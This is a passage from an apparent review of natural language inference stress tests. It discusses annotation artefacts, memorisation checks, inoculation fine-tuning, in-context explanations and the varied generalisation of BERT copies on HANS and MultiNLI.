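The gap between the benchmarks also depends on which words are removed. Without numbers, Qwen kept 97% on MultiNLI and 68% on ANLI. Without adverbs, it kept 74% on MultiNLI and 82% on ANLI. This fits how people wrote the two benchmarks. In the first two rounds of ANLI, about a third of the examples that an expert analysed involved numbers or quantities, often dates and ages, while MultiNLI's contradictions often contain "not" or "never". The results for nouns may therefore partly reflect ANLI's subject matter, not only its lack of artefacts.

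The researchers also showed models five worked examples with the nouns removed, to test whether they could learn to handle such input. These examples did not consistently help more than ordinary ones. However, fine-tuning RoBERTa on sentences without nouns raised its score on such pairs from 72.8% to 77.7%.

### Memorised text or artefacts

If memorization explained the results, models should do better on damaged pairs whose text was in their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo 2's training text for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks, because the index for OLMo 3 was not yet available. They found 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI and 71% in the second, probably because these premises come from Wikipedia. They found only 21% of MultiNLI's premises. Long hypotheses were rare for both benchmarks, at 1 to 4%.

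Exposure was therefore greater for ANLI, where the models did worse when nouns were removed. Within each benchmark, pairs with a premise in the training text lost about as much accuracy as the rest. Of 80 comparisons across models and kinds of damage, 7 showed a reliable difference, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and these differences went in both directions.

Two indirect checks gave similar results. Qwen correctly guessed hidden words that did not occur elsewhere in the pair about as often on ANLI as on MultiNLI. OLMo 3 32B's surprisal was lowest on the text of ANLI's first two rounds, which again suggests familiarity with Wikipedia rather than with the benchmark.

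These results are evidence against memorization as the main explanation, but they cannot rule it out. A search for exact matches would miss a reworded copy of MultiNLI, and the training text of most of the models is not public.

To test the other explanation, the researchers used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to split MultiNLI into easy and hard pairs, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If models rely on artefacts, removing nouns but keeping words such as "not" should reduce accuracy less on easy pairs than on hard ones. Removing words such as "not" as well should eliminate this difference.

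OLMo 3 32B behaved as predicted. It lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, it lost more on the easy pairs. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern, although Qwen lost only 2 points less on easy pairs when nouns were removed.

The other models did not follow this pattern consistently. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when nouns were removed, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage on easy pairs only when the premise was missing, and Mistral and Grok showed none. Muse Glimmer followed the pattern only for missing verbs and fully shuffled words. The hosted models may use clues that a classifier based on single words and word pairs cannot detect, or they may remember parts of MultiNLI, but these results cannot distinguish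 between the two explanations.

### New pairs that no model had seen

For a more direct test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs. Most premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, and the researchers discarded any premise that shared a 13-word sequence with the OLMo training text. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote the hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other had to avoid known artefacts, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the pairs, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels all matched the intended one.

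This produced 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without the known clues. The other 52 came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. The hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs right and 41.9% of those written without clues. The premises for both styles came from the same source, so differences in subject matter and premise length cannot explain the results, as they might for MultiNLI and ANLI.

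The table shows, in percent, each model's accuracy on the original pairs without clues and the share of its above-chance performance that remained after the pairs were altered. Grok was not tested on pairs reduced to nouns and verbs.

| Model | No clues, original | MultiNLI style, without nouns | No clues, without nouns | MultiNLI style, only nouns and verbs | No clues, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
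| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the pairs without clues. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the pairs without clues. Memorization cannot explain these differences, because none of the models had seen any of the pairs. The hosted models also showed this pattern, although they had not on MultiNLI itself. Within the pairs in MultiNLI's style, removing nouns also lowered every model's accuracy less on easy pairs than on hard ones, and the difference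 was reliable for seven of the eight.

With about 150 pairs in each style, each retention figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the difference between DeepSeek's 53% and 49% could easily be chance. The agreement between models is more convincing, but all eight labeled the same pairs, so their results are not independent. The labels of the new pairs in MultiNLI's style are also easier to guess than those in MultiNLI itself, where the same classifier scored 54.3%. This may exaggerate the effect.

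The models correctly labeled 93 to 98% of the undamaged pairs without clues, so they can make these inferences when the known artefacts are missing. But the pairs were probably easy, because language models wrote the hypotheses and every pair on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label was removed.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge other limits. They used a single prompt for each task, so different wording might change the scores. Most of the new pairs had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. Hypotheses without clues were also longer than those in MultiNLI's style, which may partly explain why they remained easier to label when only nouns and verbs were left.

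A high score on damaged text can also come from knowledge of the subject. The researchers tested this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. A classifier given only the yes-or-no questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer. But when the researchers removed the evidence, five language models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance on a measure that answer bias doesn't affect, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

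## Training on a few test examples to find out why a model fails

A model can fail a stress test for several reasons. Its training data may have contained nothing similar, in which case more varied data would solve the problem. The model may be unable to learn the skill from any data. Or the test may have some quirk, such as a peculiar phrase, that has little to do with the skill. Because a low score alone can't distinguish these causes, researchers have trained models on a few examples from the test itself to see how their performance changes.

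### Retraining on one clause

Naik and colleagues tried this with their negation test. They copied every pair in the MultiNLI training data, added "and false is not true" to each copy, and retrained two of their six models on both the originals and the copies. They tested the retrained models on the original development set, on the negation test, and on a new version of that test with the clause "green is not red". The table gives accuracy on the matched sets in percent. There are no published scores for the new clause before retraining.

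| Test set | Recurrent baseline, before | Recurrent baseline, after | Nie and Bansal's encoder, before | Nie and Bansal's encoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70.2 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| "False is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| "Green is not red" | – | 49.0 | – | 49.9 |

The recurrent baseline learned to ignore the clause almost completely and lost no accuracy on the original pairs. But with "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%, about as low as it had scored with the first clause before retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the first clause specifically, rather than irrelevant clauses in general.

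Nie and Bansal's encoder lost 7.6 points on the original pairs. Naik and colleagues write that it got worse on every test, but its score on the negation test rose by almost 10 points. After retraining, it did about equally well with either clause, so it had not simply memorised the first one. It still scored about 17 points lower with either clause than with neither.

Naik and colleagues' more basic objection to this remedy was that people ignore such clauses without practice, so a model should not need training on a particular clause to pass the test.

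### Inoculation

Liu and colleagues developed this kind of retraining into a method of diagnosis. They call it inoculation, because it exposes a model to a small dose of the material that makes it fail. (*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different technique, despite the name.)

They measured the accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI on the original test set and on a stress test. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of stress-test pairs and measured both scores again. Training stopped when accuracy on the original development set had not improved for five passes through the examples. Using the original set for this decision avoided exposing the model to more stress-test pairs and guarded against it forgetting the ordinary task. They repeated the procedure with larger sets of up to 1,000 pairs, each of which included the smaller sets.

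For most of the tests, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on pairs from altered MultiNLI training data, which were separate from the test pairs. The number test had no training set, so they set aside 1,000 of its pairs for fine-tuning and tested on the rest.

If *o* is a model's original accuracy on the benchmark, *c*₀ its accuracy on the stress test before fine-tuning and *c*₁ its accuracy there afterwards, the share of the gap that fine-tuning closes is

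(*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (*o* − *c*₀).

The table shows how Liu and colleagues interpret the possible results. A result can also fall between these cases.

| Stress-test accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the benchmark level | Stays the same | The original training data was not varied enough |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model has a fundamental weakness |
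| May or may not rise | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because their labels or artefacts differ |

Liu and colleagues tested two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. On the word overlap and negation tests, training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training data, closed over 90% of the gap between ESIM's benchmark and stress test accuracy. ESIM also kept its benchmark accuracy. Decomposable Attention closed the gap quickly too. Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail these two tests because of omissions in the training data that are easy to fix.

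Neither model closed much of the gap on misspellings or length mismatch, and benchmark accuracy did not change. On numbers, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and Decomposable Attention with 750, but both became substantially worse on the benchmark. They probably learned where "more than" and "less than" occur, which is enough to predict most of the labels. The antonym test was unsuitable for this method, because a model that always answered "contradiction" would close the gap but do badly on the benchmark.

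Liu and colleagues also applied the method to Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. After fine-tuning on 400 examples, the question-answering model BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 7%. The distracting sentence always comes at the end of the paragraph, so the model probably learned to ignore the last sentence, even when it contained the answer.

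### What a closed gap shows

By the same formula, the recurrent baseline in the 2018 retraining experiment closed (68.9 − 51.4) / (70.2 − 51.4), or 93%, of its gap on the negation test, and its benchmark score did not change. Under the criteria of Liu and colleagues, the problem was therefore a lack of variety in the training data. This is true in the narrow sense that the model had not seen enough examples of the clause used in the test. But its score on "green is not red" shows that retraining did not teach it to ignore irrelevant clauses in general.

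Liu and colleagues tested ESIM only on the clauses it had been trained on, so their results cannot show whether it learned something more general from its 100 examples.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) made this objection in *Diversify Your Datasets* and proposed a stricter procedure in which test pairs differ from training pairs in a controlled way. They turned MultiNLI sentences into templates and had crowdworkers supply new words for the gaps. From these they generated hundreds of thousands of pairs with "more than", "less than" or an exact number. For example, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2, but it may or may not have lasted 8.

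BERT, trained only on MultiNLI, labelled 39.8% of these pairs correctly. It did well after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, although its MultiNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5%. This improvement would normally suggest a gap in the training data. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same templates with other numbers. Accuracy was high for numbers from 30 to 49 but stayed below 70% for 60 to 79 and 200 to 299, even after 20,000 training examples.

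There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers between 30 and 49, so BERT could have memorised how each pair compares. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it mostly did, and conclude that the model has an inherent weakness. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the narrow range of training numbers may have been the problem. In the earlier experiment, where the numbers ranged from 2 to 999, BERT was nearly perfect after 100,000 examples. If those numbers were spread evenly, the examples covered at most about a tenth of the million or so possible pairs, so memorised pairs alone could not explain the result.

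The results were different for a grammar test that used rewordings such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". A model has to recognise that these mean the same thing while rejecting similar sentences that change the meaning. Before fine-tuning, BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything. Afterwards it could handle verbs that were not in the fine-tuning examples, but training on short, simple sentences prepared it poorly for long, complex ones. Variety in sentence structure therefore mattered more than variety in verbs, whereas structure made little difference in the tests on numbers.

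### Holding back part of the test

Researchers can also check for memorised patterns by leaving some kinds of examples out of the training data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with HANS, a test in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor". The researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to the MultiNLI training data, about 8% of its size. The pairs covered all thirty sentence patterns in HANS but repeated none of its examples. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT and ESIM kept their MultiNLI accuracy.

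When the researchers left some patterns out of the training data, BERT still handled certain ones, such as sentences that open with "probably" or "certainly". But when the only passive examples in training were ones without entailment, it got every entailed passive sentence wrong. It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. The added training also helped on a separate set of sentences comparing two things, which share neither vocabulary nor grammar with HANS. It helped greatly with short sentences and modestly with long ones, so some of what BERT learned was more general than the templates.

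Geiger and colleagues held back some nouns from their negated pairs so that a model could not just memorise the labels. They also trained models on these pairs without first training them on SNLI. ESIM still scored 98.0% and BERT 96.7%. ESIM scored only 35.5% without pretrained word vectors, and BERT scored 62.3% without pretraining. Knowledge of which noun is broader must therefore have come mostly from pretraining on text, and the fine-tuning examples could only teach the models how to use it.

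### When nothing changes

Fine-tuning may have no effect because the model was given too few examples. BERT needed about 10,000 examples to do well on Rozen and colleagues' test of reasoning about numbers, ten times the maximum that Liu and colleagues used. Researchers who stopped at 1,000 might have concluded that BERT had a "fundamental weakness" when it only needed more training.

Models seem especially likely to need more examples to handle misspellings. A thousand pairs contain about a thousand misspelled words, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and a model that looks up whole words in a list learns little from "teh" about "methids". To try to rule out this explanation, Liu and colleagues tested a version of ESIM that also takes letters as input. It did not adapt either, and they concluded that the weakness goes beyond how the model represents words. But in 2018, Chen and colleagues'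 encoder, which also takes letters as input, had lost only about 5 points on misspellings without any special training.

We learn even less about the models from the length mismatch result. ESIM's accuracy on that test started only 2.5 points below its benchmark accuracy, so training on test examples had little gap to close.

Aspillaga and colleagues fine-tuned later, pretrained models on the same MultiNLI data. These models lost at most 7 points on length mismatch or misspellings, but 18 to 31 on the tests that add a clause to the hypothesis. The clause results fit the earlier diagnosis, since better models did not make up for what was missing from MultiNLI. The other results show that neural networks can cope with long premises and most typos. It is less clear whether the newer models' design explains the improvement, because pretraining also exposed them to far more text, presumably including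 many typos.

Some of a model's limits follow from its design. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor", no matter what data it is trained on. In the HANS experiment, it still did badly on the patterns that depend on word order, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

Another way to support such a diagnosis is to make sure the training data contains enough information for the test. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formally define a test that is fair in this sense and build artificial datasets that provably meet the definition. Standard neural models failed on these datasets. Only models designed for the task, which combine the premise and hypothesis step by step, did well, but they still made errors. A lack of relevant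 data cannot explain failures on such a test, although the sentences are artificial.

### When benchmark accuracy falls

A fall in benchmark accuracy can depend on the model as much as on the test. Fine-tuning on Geiger and colleagues' negated pairs barely lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, but it lowered the accuracy of the other three models by between 7 and 31 points. If a conflict between the two datasets fully explained these drops, BERT's accuracy should have fallen noticeably too.

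The learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the model, can also affect the result. Liu and colleagues tried several rates and reported the one with the best stress-test score. The unchanged scores on misspellings are more convincing as a result, because even the best rate they tried did not help. For the number test, however, a different rate might have preserved more benchmark accuracy, perhaps with a smaller gain on the stress test.

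In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019), Richardson, Hu and colleagues generated eight sets of sentences about basic logic, counting, comparisons and monotonicity. In one comparison, John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John, which leaves open whether Erik is taller than Gordon. After fine-tuning each model on these sets, they chose the version with the best overall score on the new sets and established benchmarks. A BERT-based model mastered the logic and monotonicity sets after a few minutes of fine-tuning and kept its accuracy on the benchmarks. Some other models lost accuracy on the benchmarks when they learned to handle comparisons.

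Choosing a compromise does not always work. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested RoBERTa on statements about tables whose facts had been partly changed. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 such examples improved its answers about the altered tables but worsened its answers about the original ones. A model that reasoned from the table should handle both.

Some researchers now use inoculation to repair models as well as to diagnose them. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) does so, and treats a fall in benchmark accuracy as a sign of overfitting to the new examples. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses difficult test sets to train question-answering models, though a repaired model may have learned the artefacts of the new set. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) points out that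 the method is limited as a general remedy because nobody can list every phenomenon in a language and train a model on each.

### Examples and explanations in the prompt

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS without examples, 60.0% with one and 73.2% with several. GPT-2, a much smaller model, never did substantially better than the 50% expected from guessing. The larger model must already have had most of the ability it needed, although the examples may also have shown it which answers HANS tends to require.

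A stricter version takes the examples from an ordinary benchmark, so that the model cannot pick up the quirks of the test. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, put eight SNLI examples in the prompt, with or without an explanation of each label. When the examples had explanations, the model also had to explain its own answer. People wrote some of the explanations, and GPT-3.5 generated others after seeing three human-written ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on the combined stress tests.

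| Model | Examples only | Human-written explanations | Generated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44.4 | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 60.5 | 57.0 | 69.3 |
| Vicuna 30B | 58.7 | 57.3 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.8 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 65.7 | 73.3 |

All five models improved by 4 to 11 points with generated explanations. None of the examples contained "and true is true", so the models cannot have learned to ignore that clause from them. At least some of the original errors were therefore not due to a fixed limit of the model. But the combined score does not show which stress tests the models improved on.

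Human-written explanations lowered the scores of three models. He et al. found that models given these explanations often just repeated the two sentences. For the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", one model wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not. The generated explanations more often stated how the sentences were related.

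To check whether the content of the explanations mattered, the researchers shuffled them so that each example had the wrong one. GPT-3.5 then did worse than with no explanations. The researchers also tried choosing SNLI examples that resembled the test pair. The best of three such methods raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on SNLI from 71.9% to 77.4%, but lowered its average on seven harder NLI tests from 61.4% to 59.5%. With generated explanations, that average was 69.8%.

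Honda and Oka built on this method by using reasons for all three labels. The table compares their results, in percent, with those from examples alone and from a single explanation.

| Model | Stress tests, examples only | Stress tests, one explanation | Stress tests, reasons for all labels | SNLI, examples only | SNLI, reasons for all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 81.5 | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
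| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.3 | 83.4 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 74.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.0 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 59.6 | 66.1 |

Every model got its best stress-test score with reasons for all labels, but most of the gains were small. Scores typically varied by 1 to 4 points depending on which examples were in the prompt, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain of 1.3 points could be due to chance.

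Three of the models also lost 3 to 7 points on SNLI, much as some fine-tuned models lost benchmark accuracy. Honda and Oka suggest that a model can do well on SNLI by following patterns in its examples, and that generated explanations make the model follow those patterns less. If so, the models may have owed part of the accuracy they lost to artefacts. But the explanations may also lead a model to read too much into a simple sentence. GPT-4o made a few of its errors on Adversarial NLI by relying on knowledge from outside the premise.

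Worked explanations may matter less for stronger models. On Adversarial NLI, telling GPT-4o to think step by step, without explaining any of the examples, worked about as well as giving one explanation per example. Giving reasons for all labels raised its accuracy by about 2 more points, but cost nearly five times as much as a prompt with examples alone.

Prompting experiments are also harder to interpret because the training text of most language models is not public, whereas Liu and colleagues knew in 2019 which sentence pairs their models had trained on. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model did so much better than the others on MultiNLI that the researchers suspected it had already seen the test data. When the training text is unknown, a high score after a few examples may reflect pairs the model memorized, and a low score is hard to trace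 to something missing from its training.

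## Models with similar benchmark scores and different weaknesses

Naik and colleagues found that InferSent and the plain recurrent baseline scored almost the same on MultiNLI's matched development set (70.3% and 70.2%) but had different weaknesses on the stress tests. InferSent scored 9 points higher than the baseline on length mismatch and about 7 points lower on word overlap and misspellings.

### The 2018 results side by side

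The table gives accuracy on the matched sets in percent. The number test has only one version.

| Encoder | Benchmark | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Balazs and colleagues | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
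| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent baseline | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Nie and Bansal's encoder has the highest benchmark score and the lowest scores on the tests of numbers, word overlap, negation and misspelling. The model that adds up word vectors scores almost 11 points lower on the benchmark but higher on all four tests.

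This ranking is partly a result of how Naik and colleagues chose the phenomena, which was by studying this encoder's mistakes. Suppose two models each label 80% of pairs correctly and make unrelated errors. On a test made up only of pairs the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally good. The stress tests are much less biased than this, because the rules produce new pairs whether or not the encoder fails on them. But if Naik and colleagues had started from the errors of Chen and colleagues' model, they might have written different tests, and a different model might have ranked last. The comparison between InferSent and the recurrent baseline does not have this problem, because Naik and colleagues did not use either model's errors to choose the phenomena.

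Averaging the six tests would hide much of the difference between models. Chen and colleagues' model and Balazs and colleagues' model both average about 47%, but the second scores 25 points higher on antonyms and 15 points lower on length mismatch. Naik and colleagues found that the antonym pairs Chen and colleagues' model recognised were nearly twice as common in the training data as those the other model recognised. Balazs and colleagues' model therefore apparently needed fewer examples to learn a pair.

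Sorting the benchmark pairs by phenomenon gives different results from the stress tests. The baseline models averaged 67% on the MultiNLI pairs that Nangia and colleagues had tagged for antonyms, compared with 13.2% and 6.3% on the antonym test. The tagged sample is small, but a gap of more than 50 points is too large to be chance. Naik and colleagues suggest that annotation artefacts in the benchmark pairs helped the models.

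Artefacts may also explain why the most accurate encoder was so fragile. Aspillaga and colleagues removed the premises from the matched development set and found that Nie and Bansal's encoder still labeled 45.2% of the pairs correctly. The recurrent baseline scored 37.4%, close to the 35.4% achieved by always choosing the most frequent label. The encoder therefore seems to have relied more on the hypothesis alone. RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT scored between 35.2 and 35.5%, which Aspillaga and colleagues take as evidence that these models relate the premise and hypothesis. But a model that has never seen a pair without a premise may give almost all such pairs the same label, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it treats complete pairs.

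### The same tests on later models

Pretrained models improved on all six tests, but by very different amounts. The table again gives results on the matched sets in percent. It includes the three models that Aspillaga and colleagues fine-tuned on MultiNLI and the best results from Gupta and colleagues.

| Model | Benchmark | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Misspelling |
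|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| Best of 19 models | about 91 | 89.1 | – | 83.1 | 76.8 | 89.5 | 89.7 |

RoBERTa was slightly better than XLNet on the benchmark but almost 11 points worse on antonyms.

Models can behave differently even when they score similarly on the same stress test. RoBERTa and XLNet were one point apart on the numbers test, but XLNet labeled 90% of the entailed pairs correctly, while RoBERTa did best on neutral pairs, with 89%. Since the three labels are equally common in this test, each model must have averaged slightly more than 50% on its other two labels.

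Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, training each three times and averaging the results. For each test, they reported the best score among models that reached at least 85% on ordinary data, so the last row may combine scores from several models. By then, misspellings and long premises lowered the best models' accuracy by only a point or two. The best negation score was still 14.4 points below the same model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. They list no result for numbers.

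### Hypotheses made from the premise's own words

HANS, the test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, targets three shortcuts that a model might learn. Every hypothesis in the test uses only words from its premise. For each shortcut, the table gives an example where it fails and shows how many MultiNLI training pairs support or contradict it.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
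|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept | 1,004 | 58 |

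Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, so its pairs are also counted there. The first gives the right answer for 89% of the training pairs where it applies. The 261 exceptions are less than 0.07% of the training data, so a model gains almost nothing by learning to handle them. About half of them have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle those by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever that happens.

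A program filled in ten templates for each of three shortcuts, five in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it does not. With 1,000 examples per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs. Every noun in the vocabulary is a plausible subject or object, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Verbs that can take different kinds of object had to occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MultiNLI training data. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a hypothesis contradicted the premise or was neutral.

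Four models trained on MultiNLI labeled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly. On the non-entailed pairs they mostly scored below 10%, as one would expect of models that rely on the shortcuts. BERT mislabeled every non-entailed pair in which the subject and object were swapped. It did better with clauses after "if" and similar words, where it recognized 49% of the false inferences.

The models also ranked differently on HANS than on MultiNLI. SPINN, which combines words according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence, had the lowest MultiNLI score of the four, at 67.0%, but the highest score on the HANS subsequence pairs. Its HANS score benefited from grammatical analyses that the researchers supplied. Decomposable Attention and ESIM scored 72.4% and 77.3% on MultiNLI but near zero on HANS for all three shortcuts.

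HANS is also harder than MultiNLI for people. Crowdworkers labeled 76% of a HANS sample correctly, compared with 92% of MultiNLI pairs in a separate study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers' accuracy on HANS was nearly the same for entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

Some of these weaknesses have since disappeared. The best scores Gupta and colleagues reported were 98.9% on the lexical overlap pairs, 71.2% on the constituent pairs and 70.3% on the subsequence pairs. Half of the pairs in each group are entailed, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%. If the model that scored 70.3% got all the entailed pairs right, it got only about 41% of the other pairs right.

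Honda and Oka also tested their five language models on HANS, using samples of up to 500 pairs. The table shows these results with the models' SNLI and combined stress-test scores. All scores are percentages, obtained with eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | SNLI | Stress tests, combined | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 78.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
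| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 80.5 | 73.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5 | 74.3 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6 | 66.0 | 74.7 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar stress-test scores, but GPT-4o scored 15 points higher on HANS. DeepSeek-R1 8B scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on HANS but almost 28 points lower on SNLI. A weakness can also depend on the prompt. When the examples in the prompt included reasons for all three labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash's HANS score rose to 85.4%, which closed most of the gap with GPT-4o. All five models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what those systems can do.

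### A hundred copies of BERT

Models can differ even when they share the same design. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained weights each time. The runs differed only in the random order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

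All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on the matched development set. Every copy was right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526, though some of those 526 arguably have the wrong official label. Two copies chosen at random still gave different labels to about 7% of the pairs.

On HANS, the copies performed fairly consistently except on the lexical overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 5 to 55%. The table shows their accuracy by sentence type, in percent.

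| Sentence type | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9 | 67 | 33 |
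| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 |

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many sets of weights that work equally well for MultiNLI, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. Later work on the same 100 copies fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of copies that use grammar and another that treat a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. It cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that these groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so gradually changing the weights of one kind of copy into those of the other would pass through models that do worse on the training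 task.

This situation is called underspecification, meaning that the training data and the benchmark do not determine which of several different models training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat it as a general problem for the field. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that solving it requires more information about the task, because minimising errors on the training data cannot guarantee good results on other kinds of data. McCoy and colleagues propose supplying such information through training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena and through models with stronger built-in assumptions about language.

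### How far to trust a single score

*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) points out that tests generated by rule contain very similar examples, which a model tends to get all right or all wrong together. Each sentence type in HANS has 1,000 examples, but because they are so similar, its score is less accurate than the margin of about three points that 1,000 unrelated examples would give.

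The effect is easy to calculate. Let *n* be the number of examples, *σ*² the variance of the result on one example (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from one training run to the next, and *ρ* the average correlation between two examples. The variance of the accuracy *A* between runs is then

Var(*A*) = (*σ*²/*n*) [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

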